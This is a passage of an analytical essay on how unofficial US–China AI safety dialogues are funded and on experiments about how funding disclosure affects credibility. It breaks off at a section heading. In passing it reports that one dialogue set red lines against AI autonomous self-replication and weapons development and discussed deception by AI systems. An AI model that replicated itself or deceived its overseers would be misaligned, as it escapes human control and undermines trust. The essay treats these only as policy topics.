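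Readers may reasonably ask whether a ministry courting developers would host a meeting likely to embarrass them. There is no evidence that the deals affected the Consensus, and its text isn't especially gentle on developers. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. Still, Singapore can more easily sponsor a list of research priorities than a list of limits on what companies may build.

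Singapore's support also reaches the organizers of other dialogues. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, ran a workshop on the Consensus with the Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Their invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, mentions "support from IMDA", a Singapore government agency. That support could have been money, a room or only an endorsement. In any case, a full account of who supports the Forum would have to include IMDA as well as the foundations that publish their grants.

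### European and American public money

A government that does not want to run a conference can pay a mediator to do it. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private organization in Geneva that mediates in armed conflicts, gets most of its money from European and other governments. Neil Davison, a member of its staff, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

Core support suits both the government and the mediator. The government gains some influence on disputes in which it has little power, and it may hear early what the parties are thinking. It also keeps some deniability if the talks fail or cause a scandal. The mediator gets steady funding and can invite people who would refuse an invitation from a state. But a Chinese or American participant may not be able to tell which government's core support paid for the meeting.

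Think tanks receive government money in a similar way. The Carnegie Endowment runs dialogues with Chinese experts, and an undated list of donors to its technology program includes the foreign ministries of Australia, Estonia, Germany and the Netherlands, and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs* does not connect any of these donors to a particular dialogue. The list appears to be several years old, since it still uses the names Facebook and Twitter.

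The United States had two public institutions well suited to unofficial diplomacy. In 1968, Congress chartered the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute with a program on US–China relations. In 1984, Congress created the US Institute of Peace to help prevent and end conflicts abroad. Both could hold meetings with public money while keeping some distance from the State Department.

In March 2025 the Trump administration dismissed most of the Institute's board and staff. An executive order of 14 March directed the Wilson Center to shrink to its legal minimum. A federal judge ruled in May that the takeover of the Institute was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended her ruling in June.

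AI was a small part of each institution's work, so the direct loss to AI dialogues was probably small too. The cuts matter more as a warning to organizers that an institution with its own act of Congress is not necessarily a safer source of money than a foundation that can change its mind every year. Both institutions lost most of their capacity within a few weeks in 2025, which supports Founders Pledge's argument that private money can outlast a change of president.

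The new official AI dialogue between the US and China could bring some public money back to unofficial talks. Trump and Xi agreed to establish it during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, ending a two-year freeze, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the dialogue now existed and might next meet in two months. He had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes these plans, but neither article mentions money for unofficial talks.

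Official talks may still create work for unofficial ones. In October 2025, delegates to the digital economy dialogue run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations asked for formal links between such dialogues and the official talks expected in 2026. They also proposed that unofficial experts prepare a "technical menu" on 6G networks for government negotiators. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, writing just before the Beijing summit, wanted the two governments to begin with narrow subjects such as terminology, safety testing and joint exercises. Officials who followed her advice could start with the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary, which private donors helped to fund.

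Ministries might then decide that the experts are worth paying for, or that official talks have made them unnecessary. Private donors could also decide that the experts are no longer needed. One reason to keep the unofficial meetings is that, as Lim and Kok point out, the plans for official talks do not involve the private sector. AI companies can attend an unofficial dialogue without either government having to include them in official negotiations.

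### Universities and institutes as hosts

Universities contribute more in kind than in cash. A university that hosts a dialogue can provide rooms, meals, student helpers and visa letters for visitors. In China it can also act as the local partner that the law often requires foreign organizers to have. But a university usually helps most by persuading people to attend.

Tsinghua University is the most prominent example. Its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is Brookings' partner, and several Tsinghua professors appear repeatedly in the other dialogues. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) places Tsinghua at the center of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international discussions of AI risk. The association lists a Tsinghua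 address and telephone number as its own. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. An American organizer could not hire this group even with a large budget, but Tsinghua can invite them because some of them work there.

It is hard to say whether the state pays for Tsinghua's hospitality. Suppose CISS provides the venue and meals for the forty-person meeting in the sample budget, which cost $24,000. Tsinghua is a public university, and its income includes government appropriations, research contracts, tuition fees and donations. The $24,000 might come from any of these. Unless someone set money aside for the meeting, there is no exact answer to whose money paid for it, for the same reason that nobody can trace core support to a single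 event.

Identifying the funder would also reveal less than it would in the United States. Even if a private alumnus had paid for every meal, the university's leaders would still answer to the Communist Party, and the Chinese participants would still need permission to attend. The state can influence a dialogue through appointments and approvals without funding it. Singer and colleagues describe the association's relationship with the government as deliberately ambiguous. Its leaders credibly claim official support, but its members remain at their separate institutions and can speak as independent experts. This ambiguity helps Chinese officials, who can listen to the talks and adopt the ideas they like without having endorsed the rest.

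Public funding alone doesn't make a Western university comparable to a Chinese one. The University of California, Berkeley, where Russell and another member of the Singapore steering committee work, is a state institution, but its professors don't need a political party's approval to attend a meeting abroad, and they can criticize the government in public when they come back. A skeptic should therefore ask who paid for the meeting and also who can stop participants from coming or punish them for what they say.

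Chinese institutes outside the universities have similar connections. Andrew Yao heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which was a partner of the 2025 IDAIS meeting along with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. He and Zhou Bowen of the Laboratory are on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The two partners were hardly neutral hosts, since senior people at both already belonged to the same international group. Shanghai also has an interest in the meeting, because the city hosts China's World AI Conference every July and benefits when famous scientists are there at about the same time.

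One person can link a university, a city government and an unofficial dialogue. In April 2026 a finance institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SAIF) convened the 30th round of an unofficial US–China dialogue on economics that began in 2010. The Chinese delegation's leader, Tu Guangshao, had been both executive vice mayor of Shanghai and chairman of SAIF's board, according to SAIF's *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026). He was a private citizen and officially represented nobody, but few people in Shanghai could have had better access to its government.

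Western universities contribute a large amount of their employees' time, which hardly anyone counts. If each of the forty people at the sample meeting spent five days on it, including travel, and cost an employer $800 a day, the total would be $160,000. That equals about half of the meeting's budget, which doesn't include it. Many of the forty, though not all, would work for universities. Two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Singapore Consensus came from Harvard and Cambridge. A university that hosted the meeting might also waive its conference management fee.

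Universities pay the salaries of professors who attend unofficial AI dialogues, and gain research contacts, publications and prestige in return. A dialogue would cost 50% more if it had to pay for its experts' time, though few universities would think of themselves as funders of diplomacy, and the professors probably don't think of their salaries as donations.

### The China-U.S. Green Fund

The National Committee's partner in its digital economy dialogue is the China-U.S. Green Fund, a private equity fund that takes stakes mainly in companies that save energy or reduce pollution. The fund has also called itself the U.S.-China Green Fund, and under that name it gave a presentation to a UN forum, *Technology & Business Model Innovation to Promote Green Equity Investments* (2017). In it, the fund described its plan to bring advanced American technology into China and obtain "policy and capital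 support" there.

The fund has official connections. Startup Intros' *U.S.-China Green Fund*, a company profile and a weak source, traces it to 2016, when the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, and a Communist Party group that steers economic policy wanted a private platform for green cooperation. The fund's chairman, Xu Lin, previously worked at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and leads the Chinese delegation to the dialogue, according to the National Committee. Neither "private" nor "the Chinese government" fully describes the fund. It would help to know who invested in it, and whether it pays for meetings out of its own fees or passes on money from someone else.

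The dialogue's first Chinese partner, in 2019, was a cybersecurity forum, followed by a research institute on innovation. The fund, which took over in 2022, has business interests that overlap with some of the results. The October 2025 agreement recommends pilot projects that would use Chinese batteries to store electricity for the American grid and for AI data centers, and joint research on green technology. A green investor might profit from both. But delegates could easily have suggested them without the fund, since AI data centers need a lot of electricity and Chinese companies lead the world in batteries.

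Location seems to affect who attends. The two delegations are normally equal in size, but in Beijing in October 2025 the Chinese one was twice as large as the American one, most likely because local delegates need no flights or hotel rooms and a host can add them at little cost. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. According to Singer and colleagues, a center under China's industry ministry coordinates that association, so even a delegate from an industry body may be close to a ministry.

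Three of the eight rounds took place on Zoom between 2020 and 2023. If the other five were all in person, they would have cost between $500,000 and $1.5 million at Founders Pledge's rates.

### Companies

AI developers support dialogues mostly by sending people to them. The companies that contributed to the Singapore Consensus gave their researchers' time and probably paid for their travel. The organizers of the 2025 meeting also compiled the first draft partly from published research agendas, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the sources, alongside government institutes and academics. Contributing ideas this way is fairly natural for a company, since nobody could write a sensible list of safety problems without knowing what the developers are working on.

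The best-known meetings between companies and Chinese experts took place in private. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization that works mainly on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the meetings. The Chinese participants came largely from Tsinghua and other institutions with state backing, although people often describe the meetings as talks between American and Chinese companies.

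The convener did not necessarily pay for the meeting. A mediator might use a foundation grant, a government contract or fees from the companies, and each would give a different impression of the same meeting. If the developers paid only for their own flights and hotels, they were roughly guests, but if they also paid the mediator and the Chinese participants' expenses, they were clients, and the Chinese experts could reasonably have wondered who controlled the meeting.

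Companies also give to the think tanks that run dialogues. Carnegie's list of donors to its technology program includes Microsoft, Facebook, WhatsApp, Twitter, Cisco and a trade association for software companies. Even if a gift like this pays for work unconnected with AI diplomacy, such as research on banking security, it gives the think tank a reason to stay on good terms with the donor in all of its work.

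Investors may have interests as strong as the developers'. NCUSCR's *General Atlantic*, one of the funder pages on the National Committee's website, connects the investment firm of that name to the digital economy dialogue without giving a sum or a year. General Atlantic has invested in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the October 2025 delegates discussed the Trump administration's efforts to keep TikTok running in the United States. An investor in Chinese technology has an interest in calmer relations between the two countries. Many people without such investments want the same thing, so this interest doesn't discredit the dialogue, but readers of its recommendations should know about it.

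The conflict of interest is sharper when a developer pays for talks about limits on its own products. A company that earns $1 billion a month from its AI models would take in $300,000, the top of Founders Pledge's range for one session, in about thirteen minutes. If the talks eventually led to a rule that delayed its next model by a month, the rule could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a company could afford to fund dialogues indefinitely if doing so made strict rules slightly less likely.

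An AI company that pays for a dialogue could influence it without telling anyone what to say. It could prefer organizers who like voluntary standards, or support sessions on testing methods but none on whether some models should be built at all. The company could also benefit from strict rules if smaller rivals can't afford to follow them, as could investors like Tallinn and Moskovitz. Either way, participants from a rival country would have good reason to doubt that the funder's main concern was safety.

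The usual defense of company funding is that talks about AI are of little use without the developers. Delegates to the National Committee's dialogue made this argument in October 2025. They wanted future dialogues to include AI companies, so that officials don't talk among themselves about an industry they can't keep up with. They also proposed a high-level dialogue on loss of control with leading laboratories and safety experts, free from political pressure between the two governments. These are good reasons to invite developers but weaker reasons to let them pay for the talks, because an organizer can ask a company to cover its own staff's costs and raise the rest elsewhere.

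How much the conflict of interest matters depends on the meeting's subject. Bengio and colleagues use the term "areas of mutual interest" for safety work that competitors can share without losing much, and compare it to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. If developers pay for a meeting on how to report AI incidents or how to test a model for dangerous abilities, their interests and the public's largely coincide. Their money is a much bigger problem at a meeting on whether to pause the training of the most powerful models. An organizer can't always keep the two subjects apart, since a test for dangerous abilities raises the question of what should happen when a model fails it.

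Organizers could reduce the problem by pooling contributions. If ten developers each paid $30,000 toward a session, no single company could threaten to end the series by leaving, and a small developer would have as much say as a large one. But all ten would still prefer light regulation. Including foundations in the pool, as the AI Safety Fund does, would dilute that shared interest. Organizers would also need to keep the companies out of decisions about topics and invitations, or at least keep them in a clear minority. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, is one of fourteen members of the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

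## What credibility means, and what experiments show about funding and trust

In unofficial diplomacy, credibility is the degree to which a given audience believes that a dialogue and its results are competent and not partisan. The same dialogue can therefore have high credibility with one group and none with another. Audiences judge both competence, meaning whether the people involved know their subject, and trustworthiness, meaning whether they report it honestly and aren't serving someone else's interest. An audience might think that engineers from an AI company are competent but not trustworthy, and that a well-meaning charity whose staff have never trained a model is trustworthy but not competent.

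Money can affect the two parts of credibility separately. A grant from a foundation with strict standards suggests that somebody has checked the organizer's competence, but it may also make people wonder what the foundation wanted in return.

### Four audiences for the same money

Officials in Washington presumably want to know whether they can learn anything about Chinese thinking from a dialogue that their own agencies can't tell them, and whether China is using it to gain influence or collect information. Officials in Beijing have similar worries about the United States, and they also care whether the Communist Party has approved the contact. The scientists who take part judge a dialogue mostly by the guest list, the quality of the discussion and what their colleagues will think of them for attending. The public usually hears nothing until a statement or an accusation reaches the news,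 and then can judge the dialogue by little more than the names of the people and organizations involved.

Suppose a research institute backed by the Shanghai city government gives an organizer $80,000 for the hotel and meals at a forty-person meeting. An official in Beijing would take the grant as a sign that someone in the system has approved the meeting, which makes it safer to read the results and pass them on, while a congressional staffer in Washington would take it as a sign that the Chinese state bought the meeting. The scientists may not care much, since institutes routinely pay for visitors' dinners. If an American foundation had given the money instead, the staffer would probably relax and the official in Beijing would become more cautious, even if the guests, the discussion and the final statement were identical.

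Credibility is easy to confuse with independence. A dialogue is independent of a funder if the funder can't control what it does, whatever anyone believes about it. Audiences can mistake a controlled dialogue for an independent one, or the reverse. In diplomacy, a lack of independence can even make someone more believable. Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice minister in Tsinghua's circle of AI experts, is less independent of her government than a Berkeley professor is of his, but an American official would probably rather hear from her what Beijing might accept.

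Legitimacy is a right to speak for others, and it does not depend on being believed. A government can commit its country even when few people believe what it says. The scientists at IDAIS may be widely believed, but they have no mandate from Chinese or American citizens.

A conflict of interest exists when someone has a decision to make and could improperly benefit from it, according to *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017). It doesn't depend on what the person believes or require bad behavior, so donors with shares in AI companies have one even if they never think about the shares.

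### Policy analysts and the name on the report

Experiments can show how much a name or a funding disclosure changes what people believe, because the researcher can change only that detail. Most of these experiments come from medicine, food research and domestic policy, so they apply to AI dialogues only by analogy.

The experiment closest to officials reading a dialogue's statement was done in Canada. Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, asked policy analysts in the government of British Columbia to rate the credibility of research summaries on the minimum wage and on income-splitting, a tax policy. The research came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Half of the analysts saw the real authors' names. For the other half, Doberstein randomly swapped the names and left the text unchanged.

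In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein gives two examples of how strongly the names on a report affected its credibility. When a report by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, appeared under the names of University of Toronto academics, the odds that an analyst would give it a higher credibility rating rose by nearly 300 percent. When a real University of Toronto paper appeared under the name of a left-leaning think tank, the odds fell by 68 percent.

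These percentages are changes in odds, the share of people who do something divided by the share who don't, so they look larger than the change in people's answers. If a third of the analysts would have given the Fraser report a high rating under its own name, the odds were 1 to 2. A 300 percent increase makes them 4 to 2, or two-thirds of the analysts. A 68 percent fall in the odds would take the share from two-thirds to about 39 percent. The starting shares are invented, but in both examples a change of name would change the minds of more than a quarter of the readers.

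*The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research*, a 2017 replication in three more provinces, found the same pattern. A total of 701 analysts took part across the four provinces (Doberstein, *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, 2016). Analysts also gave much lower ratings to sources they saw as ideological.

For dialogues, this suggests that officials will find a statement signed by well-known professors more credible than the same text from a nonprofit or a think tank. But the experiment varied the author, not the funder, and no analyst had to judge a university in a rival country. In Washington, Tsinghua's name might well lower a statement's credibility. The analysts also knew only what was on the page, whereas officials often hear about a dialogue from a former colleague who was in the room, and that account probably matters more to them than the name on the cover.

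The public seems more forgiving of advocacy than analysts, whose dislike of advocacy groups might worry scientists who sign statements calling for limits on AI. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), a randomized survey experiment across the United States, found no significant sign that advocacy hurts scientists' credibility.

### Doctors and drug-company money

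Medicine has the best evidence on funding itself. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues invented three drugs and wrote 27 short summaries of trials that tested them. The trials' methods were of high, medium or low rigor. Each summary named no funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency), or a large drug company in which the lead author had a financial interest. Of the 503 American internists they invited, 269 took part, and each read three summaries.

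The doctors recognized good methods and trusted the better trials more, but at every level of rigor they trusted a trial less if a company had funded it. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash! Doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* reports that naming a company, compared with naming no funder, lowered the odds that a doctor would consider a trial highly rigorous by 37 percent, the odds of having confidence in its results by 29 percent, and the odds of being willing to prescribe the drug by 32 percent. If half the doctors would have called a trial rigorous when it named no funder, about 39 percent would have done so when it named a company. The doctors rated NIH-funded trials highest, and were about half as willing to prescribe a drug from a company's trial as one from an NIH trial.

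Some of this suspicion may be unfair to good trials, but it isn't irrational, since drug companies have hidden unfavorable results and readers can't see what a company left out. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* makes this argument, but adds that examples of bad behavior don't show how much to discount company research as a whole.

A later experiment in the Netherlands found no such effect. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of a new antipsychotic, and 395 completed the survey. Those who read that a drug company had paid for the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, compared with 4.76 for those whose summary did not say this, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Reporting funding source or conflict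 of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, also found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence.

The funding may have stood out to Kesselheim's doctors because they read three summaries with three different funding lines, whereas the Dutch psychiatrists read only one. If so, officials may be much more attentive to who funded a dialogue when they compare several dialogues than when they receive a single statement from one.

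The Dutch psychiatrists were more skeptical of favorable results. They rated the trial 5.10 when it found that the new drug worked no better than an existing one, and 4.29 when it found that the new drug was superior. Readers might likewise trust a dialogue's statement more if it admits where the two sides disagreed. That is speculation, because a disappointing drug trial and a diplomatic disagreement are very different.

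Psychiatrists who had recently received a visit from a drug company's representative also rated the trial 0.63 points higher than those who had not, whichever version they read. This is only a correlation, but it could be relevant when scientists judge a dialogue whose donors also support their labs, as Tallinn supports Bengio's and Russell's institutes.

Funding could affect trust in dialogues more than trust in drug trials, because a joint statement has no sample size or control group to check, so the funder is one of the few clues readers have. But the effect could also be weaker, because doctors have seen decades of scandals over drug-company research, and the foundations that pay for AI dialogues have no comparable record.

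### Can other partners repair the damage?

Organizers might hope to offset a funder people distrust by adding respectable ones. Besley and colleagues tested a similar idea with ordinary Americans recruited through a website that pays for small online tasks. In their first experiment, 526 people read about a planned study of the health effects of trans fats. The study's partners could be any of the 15 possible combinations of Kellogg's (a food company), Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists (an advocacy group). Participants rated on a seven-point scale how fairly they expected the partnership to behave, including whether it would hide important findings. A second experiment, with 627 people, replaced trans fats with new genetically modified grains.

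The averages for the main combinations were:

| Partners besides Kellogg's | Trans fats, without Kellogg's | Trans fats, with Kellogg's | Modified grains, without Kellogg's | Modified grains, with Kellogg's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.64 | – | 3.95 |
| Government agency | 4.91 | 4.17 | 4.97 | 4.14 |
| Purdue University | 5.17 | 4.23 | 5.05 | 4.20 |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | 5.42 | 4.18 | 5.12 | 4.01 |
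| All three | 5.29 | 4.56 | 5.03 | 4.80 |

Across all the combinations, including Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Adding the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41 and 0.27 points, less than half of what Kellogg's cost. Purdue and the government agency made no reliable difference. People who expected a partnership to behave less fairly were also less willing to use its results or to want the government to pay attention to them. (Besley and colleagues call this willingness "perceived legitimacy", although it is closer to credibility as defined above.)

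Adding all three partners at once helped more, raising the rating by 0.92 points over Kellogg's alone for trans fats and by 0.85 for grains, though the second increase could be due to chance because the groups were small. Besley and colleagues saw little sign that particular combinations mattered, but they warn against treating this as strong evidence.

A third experiment asked 222 people to comment on the trans fat partnership in their own words. When Kellogg's was a partner, 77 percent said something negative, compared with 28 percent when it wasn't. About 30 percent of the people who read about Kellogg's thought, or in some cases only hoped, that the other partners might keep it in check.

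This is fairly discouraging for pooling AI companies' money with foundations' money. The other donors might win back some trust, but people would probably trust a meeting with no company money more from the start. The comparison is limited because Besley's partners carried out the research together, while a company that only contributes to a fund has less control over the results. The survey participants, who were paid 40 or 75 cents, also resemble the general public much more than they resemble government officials such as a deputy assistant secretary.

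Besley and colleagues also draw on research about procedural fairness, which may apply better here. When people don't know what the right answer is, they judge a decision by whether the process looked fair. Few people know the right answer on advanced AI, so a dialogue's funding could strongly affect how they judge it. But fair procedure makes little difference to people who see the outcome as a moral question. Funding from a neutral foundation won't change the mind of a senator who thinks any cooperation with Beijing is wrong.

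### When disclosure backfires

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it so that, in theory, the audience knows how much to discount the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins. Estimators guessed how much money was in a jar and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisors, who had better information about the jar, suggested a value to them. Some advisors earned whatever their estimator earned. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only some of their estimators learned about this.

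Advisors exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed than when it was secret, and estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure therefore left the advisors with more money and the estimators with less. A later experiment with house prices in Pittsburgh had the same result.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) offers two explanations for the advisors' behavior. Some exaggerated to offset the discount they expected estimators to apply to their advice. Others seem to have felt that a warning gave them permission to exaggerate, since the estimator now knew to be careful. An organizer with a strong view on AI risk might likewise push harder for an alarming statement after announcing who funds the meeting, because nobody could then claim to have been misled.

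Another experiment is more like a real meeting. Participants chose between two dice, A and B, each with its own set of prizes. Die A's prizes were worth more than twice as much on average, and about 92 percent of people preferred it in a pilot test. Some advisors gained only if the participant picked die B. When these advisors recommended B without revealing their interest, 52 percent of participants followed the advice. When the advisors revealed it, 81 percent did, even though they trusted the advice less.

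Participants felt that refusing would imply the advisor was corrupt. They also didn't want to seem unwilling to help someone whose interest was now known. They felt less of this pressure when they learned about the conflict privately from someone else, could decide alone, or had time to think.

Closed dialogues have many of the conditions that produced this pressure. The organizer may ask a small group who have eaten together for three days to approve a statement on the last afternoon. Someone who has just heard that the funder wants strict limits on AI might hesitate to object to a paragraph about such limits, for fear of insulting the host. The experiments suggest that the organizer should tell participants about the funding in writing before they travel, and let them decide after they get home whether to sign. But former diplomats are used to refusing politely, and experts probably find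 it easier to object to a claim about AI than the experiments' subjects found it to reject a stranger's advice about dice.

Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias. In experiments by Koch and Schmidt, it did so when advisors had reputations to protect and their audience learned how good past advice had been. Church and Kuang found the same when the audience could punish bad advisors. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious who was lying. They argue that most real-life bias is unintentional and can't be proved afterwards. Cain ran some of the original experiments, so he has a stake in this dispute, but the objection fits AI dialogues well. Participants in a series that meets for seven years do have reputations to protect, but their audience doesn't learn after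 each round how accurate their advice was. It may take decades to find out whether a warning about loss of control over AI was exaggerated.

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to the coin-jar experiment and still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse. They also suggest that the mandate may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. Dialogues about AI don't compete much, since there are few of them and they share many guests.

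Loewenstein and colleagues report that people put less weight on a biased advisor when they also heard from an unbiased one, but only if they heard both at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the biased advice was clearly wrong. An official who receives a statement from a company-funded meeting and another on the same subject from a meeting the company didn't fund would meet the first two conditions at best.

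People may also apply their suspicions selectively. Cain's dissertation cites research in which many patients agreed that money could influence doctors in general, but few could imagine it influencing their own. Scientists at a dialogue may similarly find it easier to believe that money distorts other people's meetings than their own.

### Foreign money

Nearly every dialogue between rival countries involves money that is foreign to some of its audience. Surveys about foreign-funded nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) give some idea of how the public might react to such funding.

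In an experiment in Brazil, researchers showed people pairs of human rights organizations and asked which was more trustworthy. The source of funding affected their choices more than any other characteristic, according to *Credibility of Human Rights Organizations* (2024). People were 15 percent less likely to choose organizations funded by large corporations than those that raised money from the community. They were 16 percent less likely to choose those funded by the Brazilian government, and 26 percent less likely to choose those funded by foreign governments. The experiment did not include private foundations, which pay for most of the known budgets of AI dialogues.

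An experiment in Israel found a weaker reaction. Israelis saw foreign-funded NGOs as slightly more threatening than others but were no more likely to support restrictions on them (Efrat and Yair 2024, *Foreign Agents?*). Partisanship had a much stronger effect. The two results can both be right, because people choosing between two organizations will act on even a slight preference, but they have to care quite a lot to support a restriction.

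Americans and Canadians may react more strongly when the news is about a protest movement. According to *Muddying the Waters*, people who learned that protesters had received foreign assistance became significantly more supportive of hardline government policies toward them. They also doubted the protesters' sincerity and suspected a foreign conspiracy. On an environmental issue, people who cared most about the environment were the harshest critics. If AI dialogues work the same way, revealing hidden foreign money could do the most damage among people who want international cooperation on AI. But protests are public and confrontational, and a quiet meeting of scientists may not provoke the same feelings.

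Some NGOs already act on the assumption that a donor's nationality matters. *Geopolitical Earmarking*, a conference paper on groups that work for LGBTQ+ rights, describes how they treat equal sums differently depending on who gave them, because accepting some donors' money would look like taking sides. An organizer could similarly use an American grant for American travelers and leave the Chinese participants' costs to a Chinese host. This would protect each delegation from accusations of taking foreign money, though critics could still object to the meeting as a whole.

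Openness may help with some audiences. *Why Donors Donate* describes an experiment in which 1,016 American adults chose between international NGOs. A host government's criticism of an NGO made people less likely to donate, but financial transparency and accountability could protect against this. Donors choosing a charity don't face the social pressure that made disclosure backfire in the dice experiment.

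On Think Tanks' *Public trust in civil society and efforts to restrict it* reports a survey in which people with direct experience of NGOs trusted them more. That could be because experience builds trust, or because people who already trust NGOs are more likely to deal with them. Praise from dialogue participants is ambiguous in the same way, because they had agreed to take part.

### Testing a dialogue directly

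None of these studies tested a Track II dialogue, funding for AI research or an audience in China, and no well-known experiment has. The evidence is therefore stronger for the public and Western government officials than for the Chinese government and the scientists themselves.

A test in Washington would be easy to design. Researchers could show each official a real joint statement with one of four funding lines: none, an American foundation, a Chinese university or an AI company. Finding enough officials would be harder. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, conventionally considered a medium-sized effect, requires about 64 people per group, or 256 in all. Far fewer officials than that probably work on both AI and China. Researchers could get more data from a small sample by having each official read several statements with different funders, as Kesselheim's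 doctors did, but this would draw attention to the funding. In Beijing, a foreign researcher would struggle to get permission to survey officials about foreign money.

Interviews may be a weak substitute, because people's opinions about funding can be a poor guide to how they react to it. After rating the invented trial, the Dutch psychiatrists gave an average score of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results. Yet those who had read that a company paid for the trial had rated the trial almost exactly as highly as those who hadn't. Officials who say in interviews that they always check who paid for a dialogue may be similarly mistaken about their own behavior.

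## The claim that funders set the agenda

A funder can damage a dialogue's reputation without having influenced the dialogue at all. Critics of unofficial AI diplomacy often go further and claim that the people who pay for the meetings also determine what comes out of them. They seldom spell the argument out, but it needs roughly these steps:

1. Funders have preferences about which subjects a dialogue should cover.
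2. They choose projects that match those preferences.
3. Organizers know this and plan their meetings to suit the funders.
4. The resulting agenda differs from the one the participants would have chosen.
5. The statements that come out of the meetings therefore express the funders' views.

The argument is about agenda control, the power to decide which subjects a dialogue covers. Someone with this power can influence the outcome without telling anyone what to say. A group that spends three days on loss of control over AI is unlikely to produce a statement about wages, even if its members speak freely.

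Donors' own documents show fairly clearly that they have preferences and act on them. It is much harder to show that organizers or participants would have acted differently without the money.

### What donors want to hear about

While researching its guide for donors, Founders Pledge occasionally heard that meeting matters much more than the subject discussed. It accepts that this may be partly true for building trust, but argues that dialogues on more important subjects are more valuable. It therefore says that donors who worry about extreme risks should fund dialogues specifically about those risks, such as nuclear war, biological threats and emerging technologies.

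Founders Pledge also calls dialogues "multi-pronged advocacy", because one meeting can reach officials in several countries. It lists seven ways a dialogue might do good and considers the strongest to be getting influential people to worry about a neglected problem. Eminent guests and an impressive setting help by making the effort seem authoritative. Donors who follow this advice will probably choose the problem before they choose the organizer.

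The donor's choice can also affect what people work on between meetings. Founders Pledge imagines one country's experts repeatedly bringing long reports on AI misuse while the other country's experts bring nothing. The second group might start its own research to avoid embarrassment. Founders Pledge counts this as a benefit, but an official in Beijing might see a foreign donor setting the priorities of Chinese institutes.

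To avoid the impression that funders set the agenda, Founders Pledge recommends presenting the subject as a question: "we think this problem is important; what do you think?" The other side can then answer that it isn't important, although the conversation still starts with the donor's choice of subject. Founders Pledge also suggests that several funders pay together.

The subjects of existing dialogues match their funders' interests fairly well. The main donors to IDAIS worry about extreme risks. Its participants agreed in Beijing in March 2024 on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including autonomous self-replication and weapons development, and discussed deception by AI systems in Shanghai in July 2025, according to China Focus. The National Committee's dialogue, whose Chinese partner is a green investment fund, has discussed batteries and wireless networks. Critics would expect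 this pattern, but it would also appear if each funder had looked for organizers who already shared its interests.

### Would the organizers have planned something else?

An organizer can tell what a donor wants without instructions, because foundations publish their priorities. An organizer with a twelve-month grant like Packard's also has to think about renewal almost as soon as the money arrives. Suppose the staff consider adding a session on the treatment of data workers, but drop the idea because none of their donors has ever paid for work on this subject. The donors never hear about it and can truthfully say they didn't interfere.

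Setting the agenda is probably the most plausible way for funders to change a dialogue, but also the hardest to prove, since the evidence would be a session that never took place. No well-known account describes an AI dialogue dropping a subject because of its funders, but organizers have little reason to publicize such decisions, and grant lists rarely include the proposals behind the grants.

The best reply is that many organizers already agreed with their donors. Fynn Heide, a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, came from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, according to China Focus, and in 2023 he co-wrote a guide to running dialogues on AI safety. He probably founded the forum to discuss that subject. An organizer like him would set much the same agenda whether he was trying to please the donor or following his own convictions.

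The reply is weaker for large think tanks. Brookings or the Carnegie Endowment could hold US–China dialogues on dozens of subjects, and which ones go ahead might well depend on the money available.

### Would the participants have chosen different subjects?

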